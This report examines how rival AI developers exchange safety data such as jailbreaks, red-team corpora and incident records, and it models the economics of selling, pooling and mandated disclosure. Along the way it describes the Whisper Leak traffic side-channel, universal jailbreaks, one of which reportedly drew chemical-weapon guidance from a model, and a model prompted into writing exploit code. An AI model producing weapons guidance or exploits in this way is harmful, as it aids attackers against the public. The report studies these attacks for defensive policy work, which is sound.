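# Sharing safety data among competing AI developers: voluntary supply and mandated disclosure

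## What safety data are and how they pass between rival developers

Safety data are records or datasets that help a developer find, measure or prevent harmful behaviour by an AI model or misuse of it. They include accident reports, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, traces of attackers, test questions, and labelled examples used to train filters to recognise dangerous requests. The companies that build the most capable models hold much of this data, and specialist vendors, outside evaluators and public bodies hold the rest. Because the companies compete for the same customers, each holder of safety data has to decide whether a competitor may have it and on what terms, unless a law settles the matter.

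*Whisper Leak*, a 2025 paper by the Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or, describes a way to infer the topic of a person's conversation with a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, even though the conversation is encrypted. Many services send an answer in pieces as the model writes it, and an eavesdropper on the network can see the size and timing of those pieces. The researchers tried the attack on 28 popular models from major providers. It often scored above 98 per cent on a measure that rewards finding the target topic without raising false alarms. The weakness lay in how such services deliver text, so Microsoft's competitors had it too.

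*Whisper Leak* (2025) reports that the researchers began notifying 28 providers in June 2025, sending technical descriptions and, on request, working demonstrations. They also tested 28 models, so the number of separate companies may be smaller. By November they could name four companies that had added defences: OpenAI and xAI in August, Mistral AI in September, and Microsoft itself in October. Other providers declined, and several never answered despite repeated messages. The researchers delayed publication until November to give willing companies time to act.

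Microsoft could instead have repaired its own service and kept quiet, which would have left its rivals' users exposed and given it a security advantage to advertise. Publishing the flaw immediately would have alerted every provider at once, but also eavesdroppers. A developer can also report a flaw to an official body. OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, which covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other organisations' software, allows the company in certain circumstances to inform computer emergency response teams or the US cybersecurity agency CISA without the vendor's consent.

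### The main kinds

Companies collect some safety data as they run their models. An incident record describes an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its limits, and includes what investigators know of the cause. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The developer, or the business that deployed the model, usually holds records of both because it holds the logs. Logs are a by-product of operation and cost little, but working out the cause of an event takes skilled staff. Outsiders see only part of this information. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, noted that the public AI Incident Database contained more than 2,000 reports of harm but did not track near misses or vulnerabilities.

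Companies also gather threat indicators as a by-product of watching their own systems for abuse. These are signs of who is attacking a model and how, such as technical traces of an intrusion. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that six large developers agreed in March 2025 to share these indicators, among other things, voluntarily through the Forum, their industry body.

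Red-team corpora, by contrast, are made on purpose. A red-team corpus is a collection of attempts to make a model misbehave, usually with labels and the model's answers. Developers, testing organisations and independent researchers all hold such collections, and the effort needed to make them varies a good deal. A jailbreak is a method of getting past a model's safeguards, and a "universal" jailbreak works across a wide variety of harmful requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Finding a jailbreak may therefore be easier than judging the answers it produces, since it takes a specialist to decide whether an answer about a pathogen would really help a weapon-maker.

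Evaluation sets are the questions, tasks and scoring rules that developers, academics and public institutes use to measure a model's behaviour. They also cost money to make, and they can become less reliable once a model has trained on them, because it may reproduce memorised answers. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023), which proposes a public body to hold AI training data, points out that scores become biased when training data and test data overlap.

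Training data for misuse classifiers are labeled examples of harmful and harmless requests. The classifier, a separate program that screens a model's inputs and outputs, learns from them which requests to block. Developers also use preference data, which are people's rankings of a model's answers, to make the model itself less harmful. They commonly buy preference data from vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI, or hire workers directly through Amazon Mechanical Turk, according to Chan and colleagues. The kinds of safety data overlap, since a jailbreak that a developer first finds in an incident log can go into its red-team corpus and later become a training example. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

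### Properties that shape the bargain

A developer that gives a competitor a copy of its red-team corpus still has the corpus, which makes the data what economists call non-rival. The data are also excludable, because the developer can refuse to share them. Economists reserve the term "public good" for things that are non-rival but not excludable, such as national defence and clean air.

Chan and colleagues argue that safety is a public good, because people benefit from the safe operation of an AI system without paying for it, and one person's benefit does not reduce another's. Harm, meanwhile, is often an externality, meaning that it falls on people outside the transaction and so is not reflected in the price. They infer that developers will free-ride, using what others collect while contributing little, and will underinvest in "safety-enhancing data", such as preference data on harmlessness.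 A company that spends longer collecting such data may also lose ground to one that releases its system sooner. They propose a data trust, in which trustees manage data on the public's behalf. The trust would license ordinary training data to commercial developers for a share of revenue, but it would fund or organise the collection of safety-enhancing data and publish them for anyone to use. They add that publication would let outsiders check the data for faults.

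The argument is incomplete. How much a careful developer loses out depends on whether customers leave unsafe products, which the paper acknowledges needs more study. The argument also extends from safety to the data behind it, which may not be a public good even if safety is. If the data are a private asset that a company can sell or withhold, the company might recover its costs by selling them to several developers. It may not want to sell to competitors, however, and a public subsidy makes most sense in that case.

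Developers also have reasons to withhold safety data that have little to do with the cost of collecting them, and one is embarrassment. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had just released, to identify software vulnerabilities and in one case to write code that exploited one. Hellard, in *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, writes that Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and that Amazon's chief executive is also said to have raised the matter with US officials as a concern about advanced models in general. A government directive followed, and Anthropic suspended the model. Yet in the tests that Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes, models from OpenAI and the Kimi series found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that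 result, but security executives outside the company had made a similar point in an open letter, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The developer whose model the report named was the one penalized, a precedent for any company considering whether to circulate a record of its own model's failures.

Lawyers also worry that a written record of a risk can later help a plaintiff prove negligence. An incident record may reveal how a company builds or monitors its models. Kolt and colleagues suggest leaving architecture and training methods out of incident reports and removing the developer's name from the copies that competitors receive. They admit that a knowledgeable reader may still identify the developer from the tests described.

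Personal data also complicate sharing, because a log of real misuse includes what somebody typed. European law lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, but a person may not know which organisations hold a copy, as Chan and colleagues observe of training data generally. Each rival that receives the log is another organisation the person would have to find.

Finally, the data may help attackers. A working jailbreak is as useful to a criminal as to a defender until the developer fixes the flaw, and other developers' models may stay vulnerable for longer. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from the Frontier Model Forum, mentions safety resources that are too sensitive for public release and that the Forum hopes to share through restricted channels. Publication, the data trust's remedy, looks wrong for such material regardless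 of the economics. Publication suits preference data on ordinary rudeness or bias much better than it suits prompts that extract weapons advice.

### Six routes

Holders can pass data on by contract, by mutual agreement, by publication or under legal compulsion.

| Route | Who receives the data | Who pays | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive sale | One buyer; the contract bars its rivals | The buyer | Holder and buyer |
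| Non-exclusive sale | Every developer that buys, competitors included | Each buyer | The holder sets terms; each developer chooses whether to buy |
| Pool | Members | Members, mainly through the data they contribute | Members, under common rules |
| Open release | Anyone, sometimes under licence conditions | The holder or a funder | The holder or a funder |
| Mandated disclosure | A regulator or the public | The holder bears the cost of reporting | Lawmakers and regulators |
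| Mandated sharing | Competing developers | The holder, or the recipients if the law sets a fee | Lawmakers and regulators |

The person who finds a weakness may have no say in whether other developers learn of it. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders for certain jailbreaks through bug-bounty programmes, and participants in the programmes for chemical, biological and nuclear risks must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it legally unclear whether a participant whose jailbreak also works on other companies' models may tell those companies. The first developer to receive the finding may therefore become its sole holder, as if it had bought the data exclusively. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, however, expressly leaves researchers free to inform other affected developers.

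Mandated disclosure is a legal duty to inform a regulator or the public, while mandated sharing is a legal duty to supply the data themselves to competing developers, free or for a fee. The Frontier Model Forum describes incident reporting as typically a one-way flow from industry to an authority, and such a report helps a rival with the same flaw only if the authority passes it on. Public disclosure does reach rivals, but usually without the prompts and logs that an engineer would want, because attackers read public documents too.

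Kolt and colleagues propose a framework that could operate by voluntary commitment or by regulation. Details of how a developer trains its models would go only to government. Records of incidents and near misses, test results and descriptions of safeguards would also go to independent experts and to developers that contribute information themselves. This reciprocity rule is meant to stop free riding. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what to share with rivals is difficult, because a safety technique can also be a commercial advantage. In their cybersecurity example, a developer's list of known vulnerabilities in the software it uses would go only to government, although competitors may well run the same software.

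The Frontier Model Forum prefers to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting, and would leave near misses largely to the voluntary channel. It argues that broad reporting duties overwhelm regulators with trivial reports, and that companies will share less if joining a pool exposes them to a duty to report. Both concerns are plausible, though the Forum's members are also the companies that would have to report.

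### From shared data to less harm

Sharing safety data improves safety when fewer people come to harm as a result. For that to happen, somebody must collect the data, pass them on in a form the recipient can use, and get the recipient to act, and the action must then reduce harm. The process can fail at any of these steps, so the number of records shared measures activity rather than safety.

Collection is the least visible of these. A near miss leaves no victim to complain, so it is recorded only if the developer looks for it and is willing to write it down. Passing the data on requires a channel, and according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they run. Google instead points people to the feedback buttons in its products, which let a user mark an answer as unsafe but not describe the method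 that produced it, so the reports are hard to use. Too many records can also make data hard to use. If a pool doubles the number of records in circulation but halves the share that anybody reads, people read no more records than before.

A company may not act on a warning even when it is clear and sent to the right contact. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak and redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The providers that ignored the Whisper Leak notice had a technical description and the offer of a demonstration.

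It is harder still to establish that sharing reduces harm. McDonald and Bar Or collected all the results in *Whisper Leak* before the companies deployed their fixes, so those results cannot show how much the fixes helped. The Frontier Model Forum says that the first year of its agreement led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but it gives no figures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to publish the frequency and severity of jailbreaks for each model and the time each developer takes to fix them. Those statistics would show which developers acted and how fast, but they would not track whether attackers blocked by one developer went on to try the same jailbreak on a rival that had not heard of it.

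## Economic models of when a holder shares safety data with rivals

In an example with invented figures, two developers, A and B, sell competing models, and a testing company owns a red-team corpus that both could use. Copying the corpus costs nothing. Each developer earns 10 if neither has the corpus. If only one has it, that developer sells the safer product and takes customers from its rival, so it earns 15 and the rival earns 7. If both have it, neither has an edge, but safer models cause fewer costly accidents and attract some new customers. Under mild competition, the developers keep much of this benefit and earn 12 each. Under fierce competition, they pass most of it on to customers through lower prices and earn 10.5 each. Each developer's model also harms people outside the market, by 4 if the developer lacks the corpus and by 1 if it has it.

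| Who has the corpus | A's profit | B's profit | Joint profit | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| A only | 15 | 7 | 22 | 5 |
| Both, mild competition | 12 | 12 | 24 | 2 |
| Both, fierce competition | 10.5 | 10.5 | 21 | 2 |

### The joint-profit rule

The testing company can offer the corpus to A alone and threaten to sell it to B alone if A refuses. A would earn 15 as the only holder and 7 if only B had the corpus, so A will pay up to 15 − 7 = 8. If the company sells to both developers, each will pay to avoid being the only one without the corpus. Under mild competition, each will pay up to 12 − 7 = 5, so the company collects 10 and prefers to sell to both. Under fierce competition, each will pay only up to 10.5 − 7 = 3.5, for a total of 7, so the company prefers the exclusive sale at 8.

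An exclusive sale brings in 15 − 7 = 8. Selling to both developers brings in twice the amount by which each developer's profit exceeds 7 when both have the corpus. Two sales therefore earn more only if the developers' joint profit with two copies is above 15 + 7 = 22. That profit is 24 under mild competition, so two sales earn more, and 21 under fierce competition, so an exclusive sale earns more.

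The same rule applies if A made the corpus itself and is deciding whether to sell B a copy. The price only moves money from B to A, so they can agree on one only if the sale raises their combined profit. Under mild competition, A's profit would fall from 15 to 12, a loss of 3, and B's would rise from 7 to 12, a gain of 5. Any price between 3 and 5 would leave both better off. Under fierce competition, A would lose 4.5 and B would gain only 3.5, so no price would suit both.

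For an outside seller, the rule depends on the threat to supply the rival. If A believed that a refusal would leave both developers without the corpus, it would compare 15 with 10 and pay no more than 5 for exclusivity. Selling to both would then be more profitable even under fierce competition, because it still brings in 7. The threat also explains why these sales leave each developer with 7, less than the 10 it earned when nobody had the corpus.

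### Harm that the price leaves out

An exclusive sale leaves outsiders with harm of 5, of which 1 comes from the buyer's model and 4 from the rival's. A non-exclusive sale leaves them with harm of 2. The difference of 3 is an externality, so no price reflects it. Under fierce competition, a second copy lowers the developers' joint profit by 1 and reduces harm by 3, so society gains 2 even before counting the lower prices that customers pay. The testing company still sells to only one developer. A public funder could get it to supply both by paying it slightly more than 1, and the same payment would be enough if A held the data.

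The harm figures are also simplified because they are based on a fixed number of attacks on each model. Criminals who can no longer misuse A's model may turn to B's, in which case an exclusive sale would leave outsiders with harm of more than 5.

Some of the harm from a rival's accident may fall on the holder. An accident at B could make customers wary of AI models in general, or lead to rules that are costly for A too. Suppose giving B the corpus reduces A's expected losses from B's accidents by 1.1. Under fierce competition, A's loss from sharing then falls from 4.5 to 3.4, just below B's gain of 3.5, so the two can trade at a price in between. If each developer suffers from the other's accidents in this way, an outside seller would also now sell to both developers instead of one. Exclusivity is worth 1.1 less to the buyer because it leaves the rival prone to accidents, so an exclusive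 sale brings in 6.9, while two sales still bring in 7.

The change occurs only if the saving is larger than 1, the amount by which joint profit falls when both developers have the corpus. The saving could just as well be negative. If B's customers move to A after an accident at B, A has another reason to keep the corpus to itself. The suspension of Fable 5 applied only to Anthropic, which gives rivals little reason to expect to share the losses from each other's failures.

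Economists call these effects data externalities. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) notes that data are usually less valuable to a buyer when a competitor also has them, but can be more valuable when a collaborator does. In *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality*, Hossain and Chen (2023) give the example of two firms whose profits depend on the relative performance of their models. Each firm's loss is then roughly the improvement that its competitor gets from the data. AI developers may be both competitors and collaborators, since they want each other's customers but may also suffer from each other's accidents.

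### Selling to one firm or to both

*Selling customer information to competing firms* (Clavorà Braulin and Valletti, 2016) studies a data broker that knows how much each customer would pay for quality. Two retailers compete, and one has a better product that costs more to make. A retailer that buys the data can offer each customer a personal price. Without the data, it must charge everyone the same price. The broker has all the bargaining power and sets its prices the same way as the testing company in the example. It always sells to only one retailer.

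Their formulas show why, for example when neither retailer has a natural advantage. If profits are scaled so that each retailer earns 100 when neither has the data, a retailer that alone has the data earns 112.5 and its rival earns 25. If both have the data, they compete for each customer individually and earn 50 each. The broker can therefore charge 112.5 − 25 = 87.5 for an exclusive sale, or a total of 2 × (50 − 25) = 50 for selling to both. Joint profit is 137.5 with one informed retailer and 100 with two, so the rule again predicts an exclusive sale.

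The exclusive sale is inefficient, because the informed retailer uses its personal prices to win customers whom the other product would suit better. In the rescaled case a quarter of all customers buy the product that suits them less, whereas none would if both retailers had the data. Clavorà Braulin and Valletti conclude that a ban on exclusive contracts would give the best outcome if the broker would have the data anyway. If the broker has to pay to collect the data, a ban may mean that nobody collects them.

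An exclusive sale also requires the buyer to trust the seller not to sell to its rival. Under fierce competition, once A has bought the corpus, B will still pay 3.5 for a copy that costs nothing to make. If no contract prevents the second sale, A expects it and also pays only 3.5. The testing company then sells to both developers for a total of 7, less than the 8 it would have earned from an exclusive sale.

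Dubus and Sand-Zantman (2024), in *Learning-by-doing in Data Markets*, analysed this problem for a broker that approaches one firm and then its competitor. They found that a high cost of serving the second firm can replace a binding promise. In the example, A could trust the company again if adapting the corpus to B's model cost more than 3.5. However, their broker learns from the first client's data, so it can serve the second more cheaply. The first firm may therefore prefer a broker that learns less, or refuse to buy. If the parties can keep renegotiating, both firms may refuse, because a firm that stays uninformed also keeps its rival uninformed.

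The same worry could arise in safety testing. A company that red-teams A's model learns methods that may work on B's, so A may insist on confidentiality or choose a tester that works only for A. The tester's experience would then protect fewer users. This is an inference from Dubus and Sand-Zantman's model, in which a broker analyses customer records, but it requires only that testers improve with practice and that clients worry about their competitors.

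Sellers can choose an option between full access and none, such as giving a firm less accurate information than its competitor. *Selling Information in Competitive Environments* (2022) finds that buyers follow information only if doing so is in their interest, so a profit-maximising monopolist has to give them correct information more often than it would like.

A holder can also sell part of its data, as Gradwohl and Tennenholtz (2023) show in *Selling Data to a Competitor*. In their model, two firms sit at opposite ends of a line, and customers are spread evenly along it according to taste. The holder knows every customer's position and sets a separate price for each. With the strength of customers' tastes set at 64, their formulas give the holder a profit of 36 and its rival 8. If the holder shares all its data, each firm earns 16. The holder would lose 20 and the rival would gain 8, so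 they cannot agree on a price for the full data.

But they can agree on a price for some of the data. Some customers' tastes are closer to the rival's product, and they buy from the holder only because it offers them personal prices. If the holder shares data on the half of these customers whose tastes are closest to the rival's product, the rival gains 3 and the holder loses 1. The customers whose data is shared also benefit. Another partial sale raises the firms' profits much more by letting the holder charge its remaining customers the most they would pay, so partial sharing that benefits both firms can harm the public.

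The partial sale suggests that a developer might share safety records that help a rival a great deal while barely reducing its own profits. Prompts that extract weapons advice may belong in this group, since few customers choose a model by how well it resists them. Resistance to prompts that make a customer-service bot insult people probably matters more to sales.

### Exchanging data without payment

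Developers that each hold useful data can trade data with one another. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, model companies that use data to lower their production costs, such as taxi firms that predict demand to schedule their drivers. A firm with n data points has a unit cost of a + b/n^β, where a is the cost with a perfect model, b sets how much the model's errors add, and β describes how easy the task is to learn. They assume that both firms' data come from the same population, and they ignore legal restrictions and training costs.

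Suppose two firms must either merge all their data or share nothing. Call their separate unit costs c₁ and c₂, and their common cost after merging c. If they compete by choosing how much to produce, firm 1 gains from merging when

(2 − γ)(c₁ − c) > γ(c₂ − c₁).

The parameter γ measures how similar the products are, from 0 for unrelated products to almost 1 for near-identical ones. The left side reflects what firm 1 saves by having more data, and the right side reflects the cost advantage over its rival that it gives up. Two firms with equal amounts of data have no cost advantage to give up, so both gain from merging however similar their products are. If their holdings differ, the smaller firm always wants to merge, so whether they merge depends on the larger one.

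Under this condition, with fairly similar products (γ = 0.8) and an easy task (β = 1), the larger firm agrees only if its rival has at least 39 per cent of the combined data. The threshold falls to 31 per cent if the products are less alike (γ = 0.4), but only to 37 per cent if the task is harder instead (β = 0.5). Product similarity therefore matters more than task difficulty in this calculation. If the firms compete by setting prices, which is tougher competition, the 39 per cent threshold rises to 43 per cent.

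Tsoy and Konstantinov also let the firms bargain over what fraction of their data to share. The smaller firm then shares all its data, while the larger firm shares little if it has far more data. When products are similar and the task is easy, as before, a firm with ten times as much data as its rival shares about 0.13 per cent of it. In simulations with three or four firms, data-sharing groups became smaller as products became more alike and tasks easier.

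These results differ from the fierce case of the two-developer example, in which A refuses to share, because the developers start from different positions. In that example, A owns the whole corpus and B can offer only money. If each developer had owned a different half, neither would have started with a profit of 15 to protect.

But even firms with equal data may refuse to share. In *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries*, Tong and Manea (2026) study companies that collect data from the use of their products, such as robot makers and self-driving car companies. Incident records arise in the same way. In their model, two equal firms first decide whether to pool their data, and both must agree. The firms then install machines, which generate data that make the next period's machines more productive. If the price of output is fixed, pooling raises the firms' total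 profit. If the price depends on how much they produce, pooling leads both firms to produce more, which lowers the price and shrinks the gain from sharing. When competition is strong enough, pooling lowers their profits.

Tong and Manea probably reach a different result from Tsoy and Konstantinov largely because the two models make different assumptions about output. Tong and Manea assume that firms run their machines at full capacity, so better data automatically increase the supply of goods. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, firms choose their output after their costs have fallen. A record that helps a developer prevent an accident does not automatically make it serve more customers, so the fall in price may be a weaker objection to pooling incident records than to pooling robot data. Tong and Manea show that the size of the fall in price depends on how strongly demand responds to price,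 and for this reason they call blanket data-sharing mandates misplaced.

### Whether a pool stays together

A pool can also break up if some of its members would do better in a smaller one. In *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets*, Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) examine firms that can trade any fraction of their data and compete for customers on the accuracy of their predictions. They call an exchange stable if no group of firms could all gain market share by leaving and trading only with one another. In the model, a group considering leaving expects the remaining firms to respond by sharing all their data with one another.

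They prove that a stable exchange always exists if every customer goes to the most accurate firm, with ties split equally. This is surprising because competition is then about as intense as it can be. Their example with three equal firms explains the result. If all three share everything, each gets a third of the market. If two of them share only with each other, they become more accurate than the third and each get half the market. The excluded firm cannot break up the pair, because partnering with it would give either member at most the half it already has.

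The stable outcome is therefore a pool that excludes the third developer. If the pool held safety data, that developer would continue to cause the higher level of harm. Stability matters to firms deciding whether to join a pool, but a stable pool may protect fewer people than an unstable one that includes every developer.

Stability can disappear if customers respond more gradually to differences in accuracy, so that a less accurate firm keeps some of them. The excluded firm can then offer one member of the pair all its data and ask for little in return. That member becomes the most accurate firm and gets more than half the market, while the excluded firm gets a small share instead of none. Tang and colleagues show that with three or more firms there may be no stable arrangement, because some group of firms would always gain by making a different deal.

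In a simple version of the model, where a firm's market share is proportional to the data it receives, two of three firms can leave a full exchange and each raise their share from a third to a half, a gain of 50 per cent. With a very large number of firms, the largest gain a breakaway group can secure for all its members is about 21 per cent. A full exchange might survive if the losses from leaving were large enough to cancel a gain of that size.

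Tang and colleagues find that equal profit-sharing restores stability. If the members of each group divide their revenue equally, a firm that is already doing well has no reason to join a weak partner in a lopsided trade. Competing developers could hardly adopt this remedy as it stands, since competition authorities would probably treat pooled revenue as a cartel. Tang and colleagues also tested a method for finding stable exchanges in winner-take-all markets, using 12 simulated firms that held different parts of a California house-price dataset, and it succeeded in all 30 trials. The test shows that a computer can find such an exchange quickly, but it is weak evidence of how real companies would behave.

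### A contract that discourages hiding data

A member of a data pool may hold back some of its records, use them privately and still receive everybody else's. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) presents a contract designed to prevent this. "Strategyproof" means that a firm does best by reporting its data truthfully, whatever the others report.

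In Colin-Mourre and colleagues' model, a firm's profit is its market share multiplied by its precision, the probability that a customer who visits the firm accepts its offer. Each firm sends its data to a trusted central body. The firm that contributed the most receives all the pooled data, and the others receive just enough to improve their precision by the same proportion. If the largest firm's precision rises from 40 to 50 per cent, a smaller firm that started at 20 per cent gets enough data to reach 25. The firms' market shares stay the same relative to each other, so no member loses customers to another because of the pool, and every member makes more sales. A firm that hides records shrinks the pool it benefits from. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that hiding records does not raise a firm's profit as long as each additional record improves precision by less than the one before.

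They applied the contract to real data from Expedia, a hotel-booking site. Using about 41,000 bookings, they trained models to predict which of 100 groups of hotels a customer would choose, and measured how precision improved with more data. They then divided 20,000 records among two to ten imaginary firms. The contract raised every firm's calculated profit by 8 to 68 per cent. The gain was smallest for two firms with very unequal amounts of data and an easy prediction task, and largest for several firms with similar amounts of data and a hard task.

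The precision curves did not fully meet the condition of the proof, so Colin-Mourre and colleagues calculated how much a firm could gain by hiding data. A single dishonest firm gained at most 0.038 per cent, and when two firms hid data at once, one of them could gain up to 1.42 per cent. A firm would therefore gain little by breaking its contract. The study used real bookings, but it did not observe any travel companies sharing data, and it calculated their profits from the formula for market share.

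The contract would have a serious drawback for safety. It protects market shares by giving smaller firms less than the full pool of data, but a small developer with few records and weak safeguards may be the one whose users most need that data. In the two-developer example, the contract might leave the smaller developer's harm well above 1 so that the larger developer will join.

It also guards only against firms that understate how many records they have. Colin-Mourre and colleagues treat all records as interchangeable, so in their model it doesn't matter which ones a firm withholds. But a developer with a thousand incident records might contribute 990 and withhold the ten most embarrassing, which could be the ones that would help its competitors most.

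### From customer data to safety data

Most of this research concerns customer data or predictive accuracy. The closest application to AI safety is *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), which models a provider that supplies one language model to several competing businesses. The language model sometimes gives unqualified advice or toxic answers, which cost the businesses money through reputational damage or fines. Safety training data reduce this cost according to the same type of formula that Tsoy and Konstantinov used. The businesses invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit, because each tries to get ahead of the others. The provider may invest too little, because the businesses keep part of the benefit.

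Tsoy does not examine whether rivals would share their data. But if accidents cost developers money in the way he describes, the 2023 condition for merging data should also apply to safety data, and developers should be more willing to share when they hold similar amounts of data and sell dissimilar products. Heavier penalties for accidents would not persuade a reluctant developer to share, because a higher penalty raises b, which multiplies both sides of the condition and cancels out. The penalty makes merging more valuable, but it also raises the value of the larger developer's advantage over its rival in the same proportion.

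The condition also assumes that every data point is worth about the same. That may be reasonable for thousands of labelled examples of toxic requests, but it fits near misses poorly, because a single record may reveal a type of failure that nobody has seen before. Developers with different records could gain more from pooling them than the formula implies, or less if one developer's records do not help with another's model. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that decline predictably with more data.

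Clavorà Braulin and Valletti's finding that a seller always chooses exclusivity does not apply to safety data. It depends on customer data letting retailers undercut each other customer by customer, which halves their profits in the rescaled case. A red-team corpus contains no information about what anyone is willing to pay. If safer models attract new customers or avoid costly accidents, joint profit can rise when both developers have the corpus, and the seller then prefers to sell to both. Their measure of efficiency also counts only the retailers' profits and their customers' benefits, which is too narrow for safety.

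The instability that Tang and colleagues describe depends partly on the assumption that the market has a fixed size, so one firm's gain in share is always another's loss. That assumption fits developers who compete for the same contracts, but it is less realistic if an accident at one company drives customers away from all of them, because a developer might then want even its weakest competitor in the pool.

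The joint-profit rule depends less on the kind of data, but it always requires that the parties can value the data, pay each other and enforce their agreement. Valuing a red-team corpus may be hard, since a buyer that has read the prompts closely enough to judge them already has much of what it would be paying for.

All of these models also assume that better data bring a commercial benefit. Better safety data do so only if accidents cost the developer money or customers notice the difference in safety. If neither happens, A and B earn 10 each regardless of who has the corpus. A could give B a copy without losing anything, but B would pay nothing for it and might not use it. The testing company could not sell the corpus, even though the harm to outsiders would fall from 8 to 2 if both developers used it.

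## Economic models of how sharing and disclosure duties affect the search for risks

A legal duty to disclose or share safety data applies only to data that developers have already collected, and it can change how much they collect. A developer that must publish its bad test results may run fewer tests, and one that must give its red-team dataset to competitors may decide not to build it.

### Testing when a firm can stay silent

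In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) study a duty to inform customers. In their model, many firms each sell a different product that may harm its buyers. A firm does not know at first how harmful its product is, but it can pay for a test, which costs some firms more than others. Customers know how harmful such products are on average, but they cannot see a test result or tell whether a firm has run a test unless the firm chooses to prove it.

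Under a duty to disclose, a firm that tests must publish the result. Customers therefore know that a silent firm has not tested, and they assume its product causes average harm. If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good results and hide bad ones, so customers assume a silent firm's product is worse than average. They cannot assume the worst, because some silent firms have not tested. If customers knew that every firm had tested, hiding bad results would fail, because the safest of the silent firms would gain by publishing, then the next safest, and so on.

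More firms test when disclosure is voluntary, because they can withhold a bad result and because customers suspect that a firm that has not tested is hiding one. A disclosure duty makes firms reveal more of what they know, but they know less because fewer of them test.

Two of Polinsky and Shavell's numerical examples show that either rule can be better for society. In both, 90% of customers value the product at 5 and the other 10% value it at 7. The product causes harm of either 4 or 6. Making the product costs nothing, and testing it costs half of the firms 0.2 and the other half 1.

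Suppose that 80 per cent of products do harm of 4 and the rest do harm of 6, so that an untested product does 4.4 on average. Under a duty to disclose, a firm that does not test can sell to everybody at 5 − 4.4 = 0.6. A firm that tests can sell to everybody at 1 if the harm is 4. If the harm is 6, only the tenth of customers who value the product at 7 will pay 1 for it. A firm that tests therefore earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82 on average, which is 0.22 more than a firm that does not, so the firms that can test for 0.2 do so. The same firms test if the law lets them stay silent, but they hide the bad results, so people who value the product at 5 buy it even when it does them harm of 6. The duty is better here because it prevents those purchases without discouraging any testing.

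Now suppose that only 25 per cent of products do the lower harm. Under the disclosure duty, a test is worth 0.175, just less than it costs, so no firm tests. If firms may stay silent, a test is worth 0.218, because a bad result does less damage to earnings and not testing is less profitable. A firm that hides a bad result earns 0.129, compared with 0.1 if it had to publish. A firm that has not tested also earns 0.129, compared with 0.15 under the duty. Half of the firms now test, and the safer products among those tested sell to more buyers.

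| Products doing the lower harm | Rule | Firms that test | Net benefit to society | Harm to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Duty to disclose | Half | 0.79 | 3.86 |
| 80% | Silence allowed | Half | 0.70 | 4.40 |
| 25% | Duty to disclose | None | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 25% | Silence allowed | Half | 0.16 | 1.00 |

The amounts are averages per potential customer. Polinsky and Shavell give the net benefits, and the harm follows from their numbers. In the second example, silence gives a slightly higher net benefit, but harm almost doubles because many more people buy the product, even though the average harm per buyer is lower, at about 4.7 instead of 5.5. Someone who judges a rule by total harm would prefer the duty in both examples.

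In the model, a firm also cannot make its product safer after learning how harmful it is, whereas AI developers usually test their systems in order to fix them. Forgoing a test therefore does more harm in AI than the model implies. Failing to disclose a flaw may do less, since a developer can still fix it.

### Who pays for the harm

The examples assume that firms do not compensate the people they harm. Either disclosure rule can still be better under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay damages only if it took less care than the courts require. In the model, every firm takes the required care because that is cheaper than paying damages, so no firm pays.

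Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm its product does, however careful it was. Customers know they will receive compensation, so they ignore the risk when they buy, and a disclosure duty makes no difference. Firms still have a reason to test. They base their prices on the damages they expect to pay, so bad results affect what customers buy even if nobody publishes them. Polinsky and Shavell add that firms may even want to publish bad results if customers can reduce the harm by using the product carefully.

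These results depend on the victims being customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, such as the victims of fake intimate images. Customers have less reason to avoid a model that harms somebody else. Test results, good or bad, then have little effect on the developer's sales, so neither disclosure rule does much to encourage testing.

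Polinsky and Shavell also deliberately assumed that each firm sells a different product. If the firms sold the same product, each would have to consider how its test results affected the others. Competing AI developers have this problem, since a jailbreak that works on one model may work on another.

### Security spending when competitors share

Research on computer security deals with rivals more directly. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two firms that spend money to protect confidential records. If the firms share security information, part of each firm's spending also protects the other, and both spend less.

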